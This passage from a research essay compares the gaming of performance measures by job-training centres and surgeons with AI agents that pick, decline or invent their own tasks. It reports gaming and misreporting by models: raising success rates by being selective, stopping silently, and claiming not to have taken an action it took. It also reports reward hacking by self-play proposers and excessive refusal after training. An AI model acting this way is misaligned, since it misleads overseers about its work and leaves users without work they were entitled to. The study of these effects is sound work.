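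To find out whether training programmes select the people most likely to find jobs, researchers have compared participants with everyone who was eligible. In a Tennessee study reviewed by Heckman and colleagues, Kathryn Anderson and colleagues estimated that 70.7% of trainees found jobs, but that only 61.6% would have if eligible people had joined at random. The difference of 9.1 percentage points is a selection effect, but programme staff didn't cause all of it. Many of the least educated people had never heard of the programme, which made trainees look more employable than eligible people in general. But people with steady, low-paid jobs were eligible and rarely joined, which made trainees look less employable. The same group stays away from training programmes without performance targets.

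Heckman and Smith later examined each step from eligibility to enrollment separately. They found signs of cream skimming at the last step, where staff had the most influence. Applicants whom a center had already accepted were less likely to be enrolled if they were Black, came from poorer families, hadn't finished high school or hadn't worked recently.

But Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber estimated applicants' likely earnings after the program in Corpus Christi, Texas, and found that caseworkers there tended to accept the people with the poorest prospects. The caseworkers apparently cared more about helping the neediest than about meeting the center's targets. This was one center of more than 600, so it doesn't show what was typical, but it does show that rewarding an organization doesn't necessarily control the employees who choose the applicants. In Cook County, Illinois, by contrast,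 the center wrote performance targets into its contracts with training providers and set them higher than its own.

The government also tried to limit cream skimming with a rule. Barnow, in *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs*, notes that centers could earn a bonus only if at least 65% of their participants counted as "hard to serve". But a center could still look for the most employable people within that category.

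### What rejected applicants lost

JTPA is unusual because the government ran an experiment on it. At 16 centres, researchers randomly admitted some accepted applicants and excluded the others for 18 months. The experiment didn't cover applicants whom staff had rejected, but it shows what similar people lost by not getting in.

Heckman and colleagues matched the earnings of the two groups by rank, assuming that training doesn't change who earns more than whom. For women, the estimated gain was zero up to the 20th percentile, where people had no earnings with or without the program, and then roughly constant up to the 90th. Few groups defined by education, welfare receipt or work history gained reliably more than others. Cream skimming therefore made little difference to the program's total benefit, since the people turned away would usually have gained about as much as those admitted instead.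 Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) later found that it may even have produced a small efficiency gain, so they think objections to it have to be based on fairness. However, the estimates for particular groups are imprecise, and the groups' actual gains could differ considerably.

A bigger problem was that the targets were almost unrelated to what the program achieved. Heckman and colleagues divided the participants into 43 overlapping groups and compared each group's short-run results with its long-run gains from training. The correlation was close to zero, and for some measures it was negative. One reason is that good training can lead people to go back to school, which temporarily lowers their earnings. Measuring results three months after trainees left usually made the match worse. So even a center that admitted people at random could have earned its bonus for results that didn't reflect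 the long-run gains from training.

### Choosing when to record a result

Centers could also influence when a trainee's result counted. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes an early measure, the share of trainees who had a job on the date they officially left. Suppose an unemployed trainee has a 10% chance of finding a job each week and keeps it once found. If the center records the exit immediately, the trainee counts as a failure, but if it waits 12 weeks, it has a 72% chance of recording a success, even if it gives no further help.

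Annual targets also give centers a reason to choose carefully when they record results. A center that has already met this year's target loses nothing by recording its failures now, and one that is sure to miss it can save some successes for next year. An agent that decides when to hand in its work can time it in a similar way if the person checking it looks only once.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that such strategic reporting had a negative effect on the program's real goal. Managing the dates can take staff time away from training.

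Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* deals most directly with the effect of rewarding a measure. It compares how well a measure tracks an organization's true goal before and after the measure is tied to rewards. If people begin to game the measure, the correlation should fall, and it did in data from a public organization. A measure that looks sound before it affects budgets could therefore become less accurate afterwards.

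The Department of Labor revised its measures as it learned how centers exploited them, and Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which new measures could lead to new gaming. A 2002 General Accounting Office report, cited in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), concluded that under JTPA's successor the need to meet targets "may be the driving factor" in who received services locally. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) reviews such systems and finds that they led to cream skimming and strategic behavior, and that most of the evidence shows they did not increase the average benefit to participants.

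### Surgeons with public report cards

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery. This rewarded surgeons indirectly, since a good record could attract patients and a bad one could drive them away. The states adjusted the rates for how sick patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient learns more than the state's data contain. A surgeon could therefore still improve their record by declining patients whose risk the adjustment understated.

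David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite studied the effects in a 2003 paper, which Courty and Marschke cite as evidence of harmful responses to performance measures. They used national records of elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance program, to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. This design is stronger than those in the studies of prosecutors because the reward changed in only some places. They also looked at elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so a surgeon couldn't remove someone from the comparison by declining to operate.

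After the report cards appeared, surgery in New York and Pennsylvania shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues found that, on balance, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had harmed patients and society, at least in the short run.

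Refusing to operate can be the right decision when a patient is too frail to benefit. But if surgeons had mainly been avoiding pointless operations, the health of heart attack patients as a whole should not have worsened. The study covers only the first few years, so it doesn't show whether hospitals later used the published figures to improve their care.

### How far AI agents resemble them

An AI agent that is allowed to decline tasks can, like a surgeon or a prosecutor, keep the ones likely to succeed. It may also have information about a task's difficulty that the person scoring its work lacks, especially once it has started. If its time or computing budget is limited, it has the same reason as Japan's prosecutors to pick easy tasks.

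The motives of people and models are less alike. Caseworkers in Corpus Christi wanted to help the neediest applicants, and prosecutors face pressure from the police and the public to charge serious crimes. Reinforcement learning pushes a model only towards what its reward measures, so the small effects found in job training programmes may be a poor guide to how an agent would behave after long training. But people can work out how to exploit a rule as soon as they read it, while a model that learns only from its rewards must first decline a task by chance.

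Turning away a patient, a trainee or a crime victim can also do that person lasting harm. When an agent declines a software task, the delay may do no harm, and the task's owner can give it to another agent or do it by hand. The harm is greater if the owner needed the work immediately, or if every available agent has learned to decline the same kind of task.

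## Experiments in which models accept, decline or quit tasks

When a language model that chooses its own tasks starts to score better, it may have become more competent or better at predicting which tasks it will fail. It may also have only become more selective, attempting fewer tasks without predicting its failures any better. The number of tasks it completes helps to distinguish these explanations, because attempting fewer tasks can't raise that number by itself.

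### Contracts that can lose money

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine programming contracts, one after another. For each contract, the model saw a task, estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and earned $1 if the code passed every test or lost $1 if it didn't. The model could still see the earlier contracts and their results. The researchers instructed it in the prompt to decline contracts it wasn't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

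The tasks came from a group of 271 that every model had solved in an earlier test and a group of 193 that every model had failed. Nine tasks can come from two groups in 512 possible orders, and the researchers used each order once. A model could therefore fulfill exactly half of the contracts, and its results so far did not help it predict the next one. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or by declining every contract. A model that always knew whether it would succeed would earn 50 cents per contract.

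All the models were overconfident. Even after eight contracts, they put their average chance of success above 50%. But some changed their decisions much more than their estimates. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also learned to make money. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and roughly broke even. Greater general ability didn't guarantee better choices, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

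To measure self-knowledge, Barkan and colleagues calculated how often a model gives a task it can do a higher estimated chance of success than one it can't. Guessing gets this right half the time, and most models did somewhat better. But Sonnet 3.5 didn't improve over the nine contracts, and the other models whose profits rose improved only slightly. The extra profit came mainly from accepting fewer contracts.

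Suppose a model considers 200 contracts, of which it can fulfill 100, and it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. At first it accepts 98 of the contracts it can fulfill and 90 of those it can't, and earns $8. After some failures it accepts only contracts it is more confident it can fulfill. It now accepts 65 that it can fulfill and 35 that it can't, and earns $30. Its observed success rate rises from 52% to 65%, although it completes 33 fewer contracts. If its estimates for each group follow bell curves of the same width, its ability to tell the groups apart hasn't changed, and the higher success rate comes from selection. Being more selective is also the right decision here, because a failure loses as much as a success earns.

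With few exceptions, each model accepted a task when its own estimate of its chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined it otherwise. A threshold of 50% would maximize average profit here, but every model's threshold was higher. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, but a model that had learned to distrust its own estimates would behave the same way. For example, if a model estimates its chance of success at 75% when it is really 50%, a threshold of 80% makes it decline a task with no expected profit.

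These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The researchers had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved a task before deciding whether to accept it. The contracts also included no borderline tasks, which a model solves only some of the time. Real work has many of these, and they are probably harder for a model to judge.

### Confidence during a long task

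An agent that can't predict its success in advance might still notice when a task is going badly. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 software-repair tasks from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. A model could use its tools up to 70 times per task, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

For most models, the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models first got better at telling successes from failures, then got worse than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others.

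An agent whose confidence rises while it is failing will rarely quit a task under the stopping rule described earlier. The models in this experiment couldn't quit, so we don't know whether they would have acted on their stated estimates. Several Sonnet models judged their work much more accurately when asked to reflect after submitting it, which suggests that they had useful information they hadn't been using.

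### Tedium, leisure and unwelcome answers

The contracts gave models a financial reason to choose, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offered no payment. It showed 20 models two tasks at a time and asked each model to pick one. The models then had to do the task they picked, so the choice had a consequence, unlike in studies that only ask which task a model would prefer. The models couldn't decline both tasks.

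In one experiment, Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three kinds of task were tedious (temperature conversion, alphabetical sorting and Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Among tasks that took the same amount of text to complete, models usually picked the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the difference and a general measure of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that don't, which could be due to chance.

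To find out what models do for "leisure", the researchers first let them write about anything they liked. Of 400 essays, 84% were contemplative in tone, and memory and attention were the most common topics. Another model then wrote questions meant to prompt similar essays. Nearly every model preferred answering these to answering real questions from Quora, often by a wide margin. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an AI wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the Quora questions. The models preferred well-written questions in general, so some of the preference may be for style.

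Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because not answering lets the model avoid displeasing the user. Models avoided questions with a high risk of causing harm less strongly, and would choose them about 33% of the time.

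None of these preferences is obviously about the chance of success, and a preference unrelated to success doesn't distort a success rate. The study measured which tasks models chose but not how well they did them, so it can't show whether choice and performance are related.

Avoiding tedious tasks may well be related to seeking reward. Converting 160 temperatures gives a model twice as many chances to make a mistake as converting 80. A model that gets 99.5% of conversions right would complete a list of 80 without error about 67% of the time, but a list of 160 only 45% of the time. A list of metaphors has no wrong answers, so doubling it doesn't add the same risk. Avoiding unwelcome answers could also be a way of seeking reward, if training rewarded the model for answers that people liked. Wang and colleagues didn't have versions of the models from before this kind of training, so they couldn't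 test where the preferences came from.

Training documents can also change which tasks a model chooses. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained a model on invented documents that described most users of AI as exploitative. They then used the same method, in which the model chooses a task and does it. The model's preference for tasks that helped the user rather than someone else almost disappeared, falling from 1.57 to 0.15 on their scale. The documents contained no reward for choosing one task over another.

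Models' preferences matter more if they are shared, because agents that pick their own work might then leave the same tasks undone every time. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the models' rankings of question types were very similar, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models. Their rankings of occupations were less similar, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6, but technical and scientific work generally ranked highest and real estate lowest.

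### Tasks that nobody should do

Declining more tasks is no improvement if the agent declines the wrong ones. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of almost identical tasks, where the agent should do one task and decline the other. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 draft of a policy and write a briefing based on it. In the version it should decline, the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists 2025, so the agent should stop and ask.

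The agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that attempts every task or declines every task scores 0%, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. For tasks that change something, such as sending a message, a program checks whether the agent took the important action. A language model also judges whether the agent refused or asked for clarification, and stopping silently doesn't count as declining.

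The 17 models passed between 33.0% and 59.5% of the pairs:

| Model | Did the task it should do | Declined the task it shouldn't do | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same score for different reasons. The Gemini model took on more of the tasks it should have declined, and the Claude model did fewer of the tasks it should have done. Gemini 3 Flash would rank above both on an ordinary benchmark, which contains only tasks that should be done.

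How well models completed tasks was almost unrelated to how well they declined them. Models that completed one task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other correctly. Newer Claude and Gemini models passed more pairs than older ones because they were better at declining, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks than older ones but were worse at declining.

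Most of the reasons for declining in this benchmark would apply to any agent, no matter how capable, so the scores measure judgment more than self-knowledge. Tasks with a missing or broken tool come closest to testing self-knowledge. The models did relatively well on these, passing 61% of the pairs on average, compared with 28% when sources contradicted each other. But *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), which also tests agents on tasks their tools can't complete, found that they frequently carried on anyway. No model in that paper was best at both completing tasks and recognizing impossible ones.

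The agent also failed in different ways when it should have declined. In about 20% of these runs, it went ahead without objecting. In 18%, it neither did the task nor said that it was declining, and in 3%, it took the action and then claimed that it hadn't. The runs in which it stopped without saying so are the most relevant here, because they can be left out of a success rate.

In some tasks, the reason to decline emerged only during the work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output and continued anyway. Agents refused about as often when a task would change something as when they only had to write a report.

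### Training models to decline

The experiments in *TruthRL* (2025) used the ternary reward described earlier (+1, 0 or −1). During training, the model declined steadily more often on one group of questions and less often on another, so it had not simply learned to decline more often in general.

Pan and colleagues tried to improve on this with TIAR, the adjustment described earlier. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a set of questions, many of which have no good answer. Their main measure combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified.

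The improvement over the plain ternary reward was small. With the Llama model, TIAR did better on 17 of 31 question sets, but its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the plain reward. Each figure comes from a single training run. TIAR did worse than the plain reward at a strength of 0.3 and about as well or better at 0.5 and 1.0. This erratic pattern might be partly due to chance. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best scores in five of six categories, but in the main results it is best or tied for best in two with Llama and three with Qwen.

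Pan and colleagues don't report attempt rates, but one can infer them for the smallest set of questions, where the reported percentages are all consistent with 23 answerable and 23 unanswerable questions. If those counts are right, the Llama model attempted 21 of the 46 questions after training with the plain reward and 22 after training with TIAR. It answered 20 correctly in both cases, so its success rate on attempted questions was about 95% with the plain reward and 91% with TIAR.

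Even these figures may be unreliable, because the scoring seems to count some answers as both declined and correct. TIAR's percentages for the Qwen model imply that it declined 12 of the 23 answerable questions and also got all 23 right. The results show no gain in competence over the plain reward and no clear gain in self-knowledge. Pan and colleagues also don't compare either method with the untrained models, so the experiment can't show how much the ternary reward itself achieved.

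An experiment confirmed that the adjustment has to come after normalization. Raising the reward for declining before normalization lowered average accuracy by 0.76 percentage points and improved the quality of refusals by only 0.15 points.

### Stopping partway through an answer

Davidov and colleagues, whose stopping rule pays a fixed reward for quitting, didn't retrain the language model at all. They trained a small separate network to read the model's internal activity as it writes and estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the system stops. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on competition problems from OlympiadBench:

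| Model and problems | Share abandoned | Observed success rate | Correct answers per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, grade school | 0% | 87% | 87 |
| | 10% | 92% | 83 |
| | 90% | 99% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, competition | 0% | 43% | 43 |
| | 90% | 91% | 9 |

The language model itself doesn't change, so any answer it finishes is one it would have given anyway, and none of the gain comes from greater competence. When Phi-3 abandons 10 of 100 grade-school problems, it would have answered roughly 4 of them correctly. If the Qwen model abandoned 90% of its attempts, it would need about 470 competition problems instead of 100 to get 43 correct answers. But it would use less computation on each problem, because it quits on average in the first half of an answer.

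Self-knowledge also improves, if one counts the small network as part of the system. With 90% of the competition problems abandoned, the Qwen model's success rate was 69% under the best method that used only the question, 75% under the best method that checked once, after 100 tokens (word fragments), and 91% when the whole answer was monitored. All three withheld the same number of answers, so the difference must come from better choices of which answers to withhold.

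Asking the model whether it could answer the question correctly helped little or not at all. Its internal activity contained information about its chances of success that its reply didn't. The small network also worked when applied to competition problems after training only on grade-school ones, so it had probably learned something more general than which topics are hard.

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *Knowing When to Quit*, trained the model itself to give up. Their main test is Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four, six or eight numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They write that untrained models never refused a puzzle, even the hardest ones, and that explicitly telling models to admit defeat had little effect. (Their results table doesn't quite agree: in it, the untrained Qwen3-8B refused 13.9% of puzzles and Qwen3-14B refused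 7.9%.)

The training uses the ternary reward with one addition. Whenever the model gives a wrong answer, the trainer copies the attempt and replaces the copy's final answer with an admission of failure and a short summary of what the model tried. The copy gets a reward of 0 and the original gets −1. This addresses the problem described earlier, that training can't encourage a model to decline until it has declined at least once.

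The results show why it is worth looking at all three measures. The table covers both models before training, after training with a reward that treats refusals as failures, and after training with the ternary reward, with and without the rewritten attempts. (The shares answered come from the published accuracy and reliability scores, because the printed refusal rates don't always match them.)

| Model and training | Share answered | Observed success rate | Puzzles solved, out of 100 |
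|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 86% | 69% | 60 |
| Refusals count as failures | 100% | 64% | 64 |
| Ternary reward alone | 99% | 63% | 63 |
| Ternary reward and rewritten attempts | 64% | 96% | 61 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 92% | 69% | 63 |
| Refusals count as failures | 98% | 58% | 56 |
| Ternary reward alone | 75% | 90% | 68 |
| Ternary reward and rewritten attempts | 68% | over 99% | 67 |

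With the full method, the smaller model's observed success rate is 32 percentage points higher than with training that treats refusals as failures, but it solves 3 fewer puzzles. Compared with the untrained model, it gives about 24 fewer wrong answers per 100 puzzles. Refusals account for about 22 of those and extra solutions for 1 or 2. The larger model solves 4 more puzzles than before training, so it may have gained some competence. Guan and colleagues didn't make the trained models answer the puzzles they refused, so the models could be able to solve more puzzles than these totals include.

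Random refusals would have lost the smaller model many correct answers. It lost none on balance, so it was mostly refusing puzzles it would have got wrong. Countdown makes these fairly easy to identify, because a player can check the arithmetic and see that an attempt has missed the target. In one example, the trained model reports that its closest attempt fell short. Recognizing a failed attempt is a different skill from predicting in advance that a puzzle will be too hard. Before training, the model often detected its errors but still presented a wrong answer as final, so the training may have mainly taught it to report failures it could already detect.

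Results on other tests suggest that the models learned more than that. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that can't be checked with simple arithmetic, the trained 8B model refused about 19% of the questions, but its correct answers fell only from 59.9 to 58.3 per 100 questions. If it had refused at random at that rate, it would have lost about 11 correct answers per 100. Its success rate on the questions it answered rose from 60% to 72%. On the AIME mathematics competition, it refused 8% of the questions and lost less than one correct answer per 100.

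The larger model did less well on Sudoku, which neither model had practiced. Its observed success rate rose from 56% to 70%, but it solved 45 puzzles out of 100 instead of 51, so some of the improvement came from giving up on puzzles it could have finished. The smaller model's rate rose from 50% to 67%, and it solved almost as many puzzles as before.

Guan and colleagues also trained both models to imitate a fixed collection of correct solutions and suitable refusals, with much worse results. On Countdown, observed success rates were still around 90%, but on Sudoku the models refused more than 90% of the puzzles and solved none, although they had solved about half before training.

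## Training experiments in which models write their own tasks

The models that learned to refuse Countdown puzzles got those puzzles from researchers. In self-play training, a model in the role of proposer writes the tasks, and a model in the role of solver attempts them. If trainers rewarded only solving, a model in both roles could succeed every time by writing trivial tasks, which would raise its success rate more reliably than refusing hard ones. Trainers therefore reward the proposer separately, usually according to the solve rate, the share of repeated attempts at one task that succeed.

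### The proposer-solver loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one language model in both roles and no human-written tasks. Training began with a single trivial program that returns whatever input it gets. A typical round has five steps:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a short Python program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program. The task is valid if the program finishes without an error, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice.
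3. The model attempts the task several times. The resulting solve rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. The model attempts a batch of valid tasks, and the computer checks its answers.
5. Training adjusts the model using both rewards.

In each task, the solver predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples. A version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model for programming, improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on six human-written mathematics tests, although it was trained only on its own coding tasks.

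Most mathematics questions don't come with a program that gives the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's most common answer as correct. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model. The proposer writes questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how much the answers agree. The researchers then stop training the proposer and have it write 8,000 questions. They keep those on which 3 to 7 of the solver's ten answers match the most common one, train the solver to give that answer, and begin again. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on seven external mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth.

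Systems from 2026 extend the loop to tasks that use software tools. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores a software environment and carries out its own task before handing it over. The state it reaches becomes the test of success, so the task is known to be possible. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, an agent trained this way completed about 60% of tasks, compared with 63% for one trained on human-written tasks.

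### Why middling difficulty helps

These systems mostly use the kind of training described earlier for DeepSeek, which compares each attempt with the average for its group. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the solver learns nothing. Liu, Belli and colleagues give the probability of this for a group of *G* attempts at a task with solve rate *p*:

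**chance that all attempts agree = *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ**

With eight attempts per task, it works out as follows:

| Solve rate | Groups in which all eight attempts agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 30% or 70% | 6% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% |

A trainer whose tasks all have a solve rate of 95% therefore wastes about two thirds of the groups. But by this calculation there is little reason to insist on exactly 50%, because at 30% only 6% of groups are wasted. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) aim lower in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, counting a task as useful if the solver succeeds in one, two or three of eight attempts. Rare successes also count for more in this kind of training. A single success in eight attempts scores about +2.6, while each of four successes scores +1.

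### What the proposer is paid for

Zhao and colleagues give the proposer a reward of one minus the solve rate if some attempts succeed and some fail, and zero otherwise. A very hard task usually has no successes in a small sample and so gets no reward, even though the rule seems to favor the hardest solvable tasks. With eight attempts at a task whose true solve rate is *p*, the average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is highest when *p* is about 26%.

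R-Zero's reward is 1 − 2 × |agreement − 0.5|, where agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of the answers match. Explorer-Zero uses the same formula with the true solve rate in place of agreement, and adds bonuses for subtasks and varied actions. *ANCORA* (2026) considers the reward 4*p*(1 − *p*), which also peaks when the solve rate *p* is 50%, but its main experiment rewards only tasks that the solver completes exactly once in a fixed number of attempts.

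These are the average rewards for a well-posed task with a known answer and eight attempts:

| Solve rate | One minus the solve rate | Peak at 50% (R-Zero's formula) | Exactly one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reward that peaks at 50%, but sets it to zero if a task fails a quality check. The proposer writes some of its tasks using a "skill", a package of instructions, examples and checking programs for one kind of task. Such a task passes if it has the right format, the skill's programs accept it, and the solver's most common answer matches the proposer's.

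None of these formulas distinguishes between two valid tasks with the same solve rate, even if only one teaches the solver something useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure the difference. For each task that the solver sometimes completes, the method calculates how training on a verified solution would change the solver's parameters, and it does the same for a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

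A more direct method, called SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and measures how much the copy improves. This requires much more computation. In the CompassPlay experiments, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95.

Even measuring the solve rate can take too long, since one attempt at a software-engineering task may take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues instead train a small network to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether a task's solve rate will fall in their target range. With a 3-billion-parameter solver, this raised the share of coding tasks in the range from 10.1% to 20.0%. The result comes from real attempts by the solver, but it shows only how difficult the tasks are, not how much the solver would gain from practicing on them.

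### How ill-posed tasks earn reward

Suppose a proposer writes: "Tom lives 3 km from school and Ana lives 1 km from school, on the same road. How far apart do they live?" The answer is 2 km if they live on the same side of the school and 4 km if they live on opposite sides. A solver that chooses between these readings at random will match the proposer's answer half the time, and getting better at mathematics won't change that.

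If the solver initially answers a clear question correctly 50% of the time, the proposer's reward for that question falls as the solver improves. Once the solver is right 95% of the time, R-Zero's formula gives an average reward of only about 0.10. The reward for the question about Tom and Ana stays at about 0.75 when the solver answers it ten times, however able the solver becomes.

R-Zero's filter makes this worse. It keeps questions that get between 3 and 7 matching answers out of ten. The ambiguous question has an 89% chance of passing, while the clear question that the solver has nearly mastered has a 1% chance. Huang, Yu and colleagues expected the filter to remove ambiguous questions, because very low agreement often means that a question has no clear answer. The filter removes such questions when the answers are scattered, but usually misses them when the answers split evenly between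 two. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) says the reward captures "only how confused the solver is".

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by having a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.6% were valid. Even so, Huang, Yu and colleagues found that removing the filter lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4. The filter presumably helps by discarding questions too easy to teach the solver anything.

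To find out whether invalid questions are harmful, Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had repaired those 507. The first averaged 46.5 on outside mathematics tests and the second 49.9. Some of the difference may come from GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at writing questions, although it was told to keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible.

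The solver's most common answers also became less reliable. Huang, Yu and colleagues compared them with answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that the share matching fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 72% to 61%, in a system that generates questions about images.

### Checks on the tasks

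In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of checking tasks and changing rewards. Their solver predicts what a Python program will print. The check admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Some solvers earned reward for matching the real output and others for agreeing with their own other attempts. Under all four combinations of rewards they tried, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% with the check and fell below 1% without it.

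Without the check, proposers wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displayed decimals, so even the real output was unreliable. The solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to its maximum and their accuracy was close to zero. Ambiguous programs then earned more reward than clear ones.

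Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without the check, but a second experiment limits this conclusion to languages that allow ambiguous programs. They repeated the comparison in a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output. Without the check, solvers rewarded for the real output finished at 50% and 58%, near the starting accuracy of 53%. Solvers rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%.

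Running a program twice is a weak test in principle. A program that prints one of two outputs at random would pass half the time, but with ten runs it would pass only once in 512. The third check in Skill Self-Play has a similar weakness. With ten attempts, the proposer's answer to the question about Tom and Ana would be the most common one about 38% of the time, so the skill's own programs would have to catch what this check misses.

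### Repeated and copied tasks

A task can be valid and still teach nothing new. Three types of question made up 59.5% of Li and colleagues' sample of R-Zero's fifth-round questions. R-Zero penalizes repetition by subtracting from each question's reward the share of the batch made up of similar questions. But it measures similarity by wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups. If a type makes up 22% of a batch, each of its questions should lose 0.22, but each loses only 0.01 if the type is split into 22 equal groups.

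Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognize invalid questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments. The proposer then gets a negative reward if more than half of the solver's answers call a question invalid, and no reward if the question is of the same type as any of eight others from the batch. After ten rounds, R-Quest averaged 51.9 on outside mathematics tests. R-Zero averaged 34.6, well below the untrained model's 46.2. A proposer could still learn which flaws the solver fails to notice, because the solver's judgment is part of the reward.

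Even a perfect checker doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. CompassPlay was also tested on theorems in Lean, where a computer verifies every proof. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and earned reward if its new theorem would change the solver in the same way as the original. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of the ones the proposer had received, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share of near-copies below 0.5% from iteration 60 on.

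Other rewards have needed similar fixes. *G-Zero* (2026) rewards a proposer for hints that change another model's response, and penalizes long hints because the proposer might otherwise increase its reward by writing more. Wolf and colleagues found that a proposer trained against a single prediction network drifted towards one topic. Using the lowest score from several networks reduced both the drift and the gain in useful tasks.

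### What training the proposer adds

Several papers compare full self-play with a version that trains only the solver and uses an untrained proposer to supply the tasks. The scores below are averages on outside tests.

| System and tests | Before training | Solver only | Solver and proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, coding and mathematics | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.1 |
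| Skill Self-Play, use of software tools | 60.2 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| Absolute Zero's reward, rerun for CompassPlay, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| The same rerun, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |

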